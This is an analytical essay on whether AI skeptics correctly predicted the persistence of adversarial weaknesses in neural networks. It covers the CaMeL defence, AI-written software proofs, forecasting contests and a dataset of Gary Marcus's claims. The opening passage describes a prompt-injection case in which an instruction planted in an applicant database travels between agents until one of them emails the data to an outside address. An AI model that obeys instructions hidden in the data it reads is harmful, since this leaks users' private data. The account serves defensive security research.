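**Communication between agents.** CaMeL can fail to protect a team of agents even when it protects each one individually. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. They planted an instruction in the applicant database to also email the data to an outside address. The first two agents stored the text safely, but the coordinating agent included it in its message to the third. The third agent treated that message as a trusted request from its user and sent the email.

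The researchers fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately, which reduced successful attacks from 0.2% to none in their tests. Programmers cannot use the same kind of fix for open-ended requests, because the danger comes from what the user asked for.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) considers general-purpose agents unlikely to offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection, so it recommends building agents for particular jobs. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The paper applies design patterns based on this principle to ten examples, from simple assistants to software engineering agents.

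Researchers are extending the approach to harder cases. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the plan is written before the agent looks at anything. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it runs, which lets them enforce rules about the order of actions, such as never disconnecting a computer from the network without first getting approval. Their method caught all seven unsafe plans they wrote to test it.

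### Software proofs written by AI

Exact rules can also make an unreliable network safe to use in software verification. A language model writes a proof that a program has a certain property, and a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it does not matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is also small enough for people to verify.

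In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify one operating system kernel, seL4. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* gives the example of a library for RISC-V chips. Single-threaded test programs built from that library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

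As with CaMeL, the guarantee covers only what the rules state. A proof about memory errors does not rule out other bugs, or memory errors on inputs larger than those the proof covers. It would not stop prompt injection, since an email program with no memory errors will still send a bank statement to a thief if an agent tells it to.

### How much credit the skeptics deserve

CaMeL is a better example of the skeptics' remedy than a chatbot with a code interpreter. In CaMeL, explicit rules determine whether each action is allowed, and Nikolaou and colleagues describe their extension of it as neurosymbolic. Anyone who argues that neural networks need symbolic components to be reliable can fairly cite CaMeL's results.

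But these rules come from computer security. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) classifies CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems as forms of classical integrity protection. The ideas behind CaMeL's data tracking go back to the 1970s. Engineers developed them to control what untrusted programs could do, whether or not those programs contained neural networks.

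Like other agents, CaMeL relies on neural networks for the inference and abstraction that Marcus wanted symbols to provide. One model works out what the user wants, and another works out what the meeting notes mean. The interpreter records that an address came from the notes, but has no concept of Bob to check it against. A company might use similar rules to protect itself from a gullible employee, such as requiring approval before anyone sends files to a new address, but the rules wouldn't make the employee less gullible.

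CaMeL therefore supports the claim that symbolic rules can limit the damage from a fooled network, but not the claim that symbols make networks harder to fool. The rules of arithmetic similarly limited which wrong sums an attacker could produce. CaMeL's approach also needs an action that software can block independently of the network's judgement. It helps much less with an image classifier that mistakes a turtle for a rifle, because the misclassification is itself the failure.

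## Does the record count as a confirmed prediction, and is it the skeptics' best?

Skeptics usually get credit for forecasting that neural networks would remain easy to fool, rather than for their remedy, which is what CaMeL's results concern. Attacks have continued, and few of the skeptics' other forecasts have held up so well. But they stated this one loosely, and most researchers who worked on attacks expected the same thing, so it is weak evidence that the skeptics understood the problem better than other people did.

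### Four tests of a prediction

A prediction deserves credit to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. Someone made it before the outcome.
2. It was specific enough to fail.
3. Few other informed people expected the same outcome.
4. The outcome is clear enough to settle the matter.

A horoscope predicting "a challenge this month" is written before the outcome, but nothing that happens could prove it wrong. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow could turn out wrong, but everybody already expects the sun to rise.

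Philosophers of science call fitting a theory to known facts "accommodation", and many give it less credit than prediction, because someone who already knows the facts can keep adjusting a theory until it fits them. A standard example is Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, which arranged about 60 known elements and left gaps for undiscovered ones, which he described. When chemists discovered gallium in 1875 and scandium in 1879, both fitted his descriptions well, and this did more for the table's reputation than the elements he had already known about.

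Other philosophers reply that the date of a prediction is not evidence in itself. They compare theories by how probable each makes the facts, a quantity called the likelihood, which is the same whether the theory or the facts came first. In 1915, Einstein's general relativity explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. Physicists still count this as strong evidence for the theory, because it had no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to fit the drift. On this view, an early date is useful only as a sign that nobody tailored the theory to the facts.

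On either view, the skeptics deserve little credit for predicting that adversarial examples exist. Marcus explained them in 2018, five years after Szegedy and colleagues found them, and he had to loosen his 1998 idea of a training space to do so.

The next table applies the tests to the four claims that people run together when they say the skeptics were right.

| Claim | Made before the outcome? | Specific enough to fail? | Expected by few others? | Clearly resolved? |
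|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks can be fooled | No | Yes | Yes, but the skeptics did not expect it either | Yes, it is true |
| The weakness will last | Yes, by 2018 or 2019 | Partly | No | Yes, if any successful attack counts |
| It comes from distance from the training data and a lack of abstractions | No | Partly | Partly | No, the evidence is mixed |
| Symbols would cure it | Yes | Only if someone names the system and the attack | Yes | No |

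The forecast that the weakness would last comes closest to counting as a confirmed prediction. Mitchell implied it in 2018 and Chollet all but stated it in 2019, but neither gave a date, a kind of system or a level of difficulty. Whether such a forecast succeeds depends on those details. A forecast that contestants in 2026 would still break every leading model at least once would have done well, since all 24 models that Gray Swan ranked in November had a break rate above zero, but one that amateurs would still break the best models within minutes would have failed.

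The skeptics had a better chance of making a distinctive prediction with their proposed remedy, hybrids of neural networks and logic. Few robustness researchers expected logic to fix the vulnerability, and in 2018 hardly anyone had compared hybrids with matched networks under attack. If hybrids had clearly won such comparisons, the skeptics could have claimed a success that others had not expected. So far, the results are too mixed and the systems too small to support that claim.

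### What professional forecasters expected

A forecasting contest gives a rough idea of what informed people expected. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores and competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. The table gives their central forecasts for 2022.

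| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | Classifying small photographs under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

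Robustness was the only one of the four to fall short of its forecast. It missed by only 3.8 percentage points, and the result was within the range the forecasters had thought plausible. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given a 90% probability. They had expected a MATH score of about 52% in 2025, and AI nearly reached it three years early. Robust accuracy did not reach the forecast 70.4% until 2023, at least six months late.

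The gap widened in the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The Hypermind forecasters again badly underestimated the MMLU score, but this time the MATH score was within their range. The review covered only these two benchmarks. On RobustBench, the record for robust accuracy rose by less than eight points between the start of the contest and April 2026.

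Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament for 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with strong general forecasting records. In the first stage, according to Steinhardt, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. The best score passed 55% in 2023.

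So robustness did lag behind capabilities. The size of the lag is hard to judge because a point on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on another. The lag may also reflect how much work researchers put into each area. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Eli Lifland, who came 70th of 146 forecasters in the contest's 2022 round, attributes his mistakes to underestimating how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 made language models popular. Robust image classification had no comparable surge of interest.

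The contest gives the skeptics mixed support. Forecasters were too optimistic about robustness, as a skeptic would have warned them. But even their central forecast of 70.4% meant an attacker could defeat the best classifier on almost three pictures in ten, so they did not expect the problem to be solved within the year. Specialists in attacks, such as Goodfellow and Song, were no more hopeful.

### How much persistence proves

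A calculation with invented figures shows why other people's expectations matter. Suppose three accounts of the weakness each give a different probability that it would still exist in 2026.

| Account | Illustrative probability that the weakness persists |
|---|---|
| Skeptics' account: networks can be fooled because they lack symbols and abstractions | 0.9 |
| Learned-classifier account: anything that learns to classify from examples can be fooled | 0.9 |
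| Scale account: larger models and more data will fix the problem | 0.2 |

Bayes' theorem says how to update the odds between any two accounts, A and B, once the outcome is known:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the outcome under A / probability of the outcome under B).

Persistence favours the skeptics' account and the learned-classifier account each over the scale account by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5 to 1. It does not change the odds between the skeptics' account and the learned-classifier account, because that ratio is 0.9 / 0.9, or 1.

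Someone who first thought the three accounts equally likely would end up giving 45% to the skeptics' account, 45% to the learned-classifier account and 10% to the scale account. Someone who started with 10% for the skeptics' account, 40% for the learned-classifier account and 50% for the scale account would end up with about 16%, 65% and 18%. This second person should think the skeptics' account more likely than before, but should still think the learned-classifier account four times as likely as the skeptics'.

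The ratio of 4.5 also depends on what counts as persistence. If it means only that some attack still works, a believer in scale might have given it a probability of 0.8, since a much stronger model could still fail occasionally. The ratio would then be 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, and the outcome would be almost no evidence for the skeptics' view. A bolder forecast could have been stronger evidence if it came true, but it would also have been more likely to fail.

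Only comparisons with hybrids can distinguish the skeptics' account from the learned-classifier account, because both predict that attacks on neural networks will keep succeeding. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hybrid has an 80% chance of resisting attacks on photographs better than a matched network if the skeptics' account is right, and a 30% chance if the learned-classifier account is right. A win for the hybrid would then favour the skeptics' account by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1, while any other result would favour the learned-classifier account by 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5 to 1.

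In tests, hybrids have resisted attack better than plain networks at arithmetic with handwritten digits, but worse on several other tasks. A skeptic can reasonably say that these small hybrids had not learned the right abstractions. But if only hybrids that resist attack count as having learned them, no comparison could ever show that the skeptics are wrong.

### Questions that later models answered

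Skeptics have done much worse when they treated particular neural network failures as signs of a lasting limit. Todd (2025) traces one series of examples in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. In January 2020, Marcus published some easy problems that GPT-2 could not solve and called its failures a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. GPT-3 solved most of the problems. Marcus then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 could not solve, and GPT-4 solved most of those.

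In February 2025 Marcus tried again with the free version of ChatGPT. He asked it for a table of every US state with its population, area and median household income, and it left some states out. Todd gave the same task to o1, a reasoning model available for $20 a month. It listed all 50 states and made none of the errors Marcus had identified, though Todd expected some figures were still wrong.

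The blogger Scott Alexander had made a similar argument in 2022. His Astral Codex Ten post *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes Marcus's reply. Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given question had gone up, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

That reply is hard to test with ordinary questions, because anyone defending it can treat every corrected answer as a patch. Attackers test it better, since they search for new failures after developers have fixed the old ones. If the fixes had removed the underlying problem, attackers would eventually stop finding new failures. They still find them, although some may have different causes from the ordinary mistakes.

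Alexander also bet money on his view. In 2022, image generators often muddled complicated requests, for example by giving an object to the wrong character. He bet a reader called Vitor that AI would overcome such errors within three years. The index in Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus* lists two of Alexander's posts about the bet, "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs" and "I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months".

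The second title was premature. Readers objected that the pictures still did not match the requests, and Alexander agreed to wait. A newer model met the bet's terms in 2025. Marcus was not a party to the bet, but the outcome counts against his view that such errors showed that a different approach was needed. It does not prove that size alone fixed the errors, because the design of image generators had also changed.

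### Mathematics

Forecasts about mathematics have become outdated even faster. In 2022 Marcus predicted that AI in 2029 would still be unable to translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The forecast already looks wrong, three years before 2029, although one success does not show that AI can translate every proof.

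People other than the skeptics also underestimated AI here. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its writer had made in January, including one that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of specialised theorems, the writer decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but then found on closer inspection that the case was more ambiguous. A much clearer example came in November, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

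### Reliability and the limits of scale

Marcus's broader complaint, that nobody can fully rely on language models, has held up better. He made it about GPT-2, and models that answer far harder questions still sometimes confidently state falsehoods. But reliability is a matter of degree. GPT-2 could not do simple subtraction, while current models often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day. A forecast that models would remain imperfect was almost certain to come true. The stronger forecast, that they would remain too unreliable for serious work, has failed in programming and mathematics.

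In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) also claimed success on a larger question, writing that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence, as he had long argued it would. But developers had by then begun to combine larger models with longer reasoning and software tools, so a forecast about pure scaling no longer describes their approach. The forecast was also not distinctive, since Marcus said in *OpenAI’s Waterloo?* that dozens if not hundreds of others had spoken out against relying on scale.

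### A dataset of 2,218 claims

Individual examples are easy to select, so a systematic count would be more useful. In March 2026, someone using the name davegoldblatt published one, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. It scores 2,218 claims against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. The claims come from 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022.

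AI models scored the claims. Claude judged each one without recording its reasons or sources. ChatGPT cross-checked more cautiously, grouping the claims into 164 themes and comparing them with documents from AI companies. A final step reconciled the two sets of results. Overall, Marcus was scored as right more often than wrong on claims that the available evidence could settle.

The results differed by topic. In a Hacker News discussion, davegoldblatt said that the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about an AI investment bubble. The remaining claims were not necessarily wrong in the first group or right in the second, because the evidence could also be mixed or incomplete. The worst results were for claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, which Marcus made more often even as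 the evidence against them grew.

The bubble scores may already be out of date. On 5 November 2026, after a sharp fall in share prices, Marcus wrote in *Marcus on AI* that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped".

Security claims seem to have done well. In the same discussion, davegoldblatt listed them among the groups on which Claude and ChatGPT agreed with high confidence, but gave no percentage. Their agreement is only modest support, because the two models were trained on much of the same text and could share the same mistakes.

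Other participants found more serious problems. One pointed to a claim that Tesla's product names mislead customers and could cause deaths. Claude had marked it as supported, but the dataset included no evidence for that rating. Another noted that many of the supported claims were vague, obvious or matters of opinion, such as the claim that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand. davegoldblatt responded to the criticism about missing evidence by agreeing that the dataset was closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict".

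The dataset is also less useful for judging forecasts because it counts descriptions of the present alongside predictions. If researchers show that a chatbot is open to prompt injection and Marcus says so within a week, he is correct but has predicted nothing. Even a perfect score on security would therefore show only that he had described the weakness accurately, not that he had foreseen how long it would last. Separating out the forecasts, recording the evidence for each verdict and having people check a random sample would improve the dataset.

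### Is it the skeptics' best forecast?

The argument for calling it the skeptics' best prediction is that it has held for so long. Later models solved most of the problems Marcus posed to GPT-2 and GPT-3, usually within a few years, and AI has overtaken Chollet's forecast about writing code and Marcus's about checking proofs. Over the same period, even as models became much more capable, attackers have broken every major kind of neural network they have seriously tried to break, including image classifiers, Go programs, chatbots and agents.

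The first objection to counting the record as a confirmed prediction is that supporters put the forecast together afterward, from Mitchell's argument about scale, Chollet's remark about fundamental brittleness and Marcus's general warnings. Marcus did not forecast in 2018 that attacks would continue, and he left adversarial attacks out when he graded his own predictions in 2024. Supporters can also easily pick out a successful forecast in hindsight and call it the best, because a person who makes 20 independent forecasts, each with an even chance of coming true, is almost certain to get at least one right.

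The forecast was also safe. Few specialists would have disagreed if Marcus had predicted in 2018 that attacks on neural networks would still work in 2026. By contrast, many people in AI disagreed when he predicted that larger language models would remain as unreliable as GPT-2, so he would have earned a lot of credit if he had been right. The forecast that attacks would keep working is probably the skeptics' most accurate, but it did little to distinguish them from the researchers building defences.
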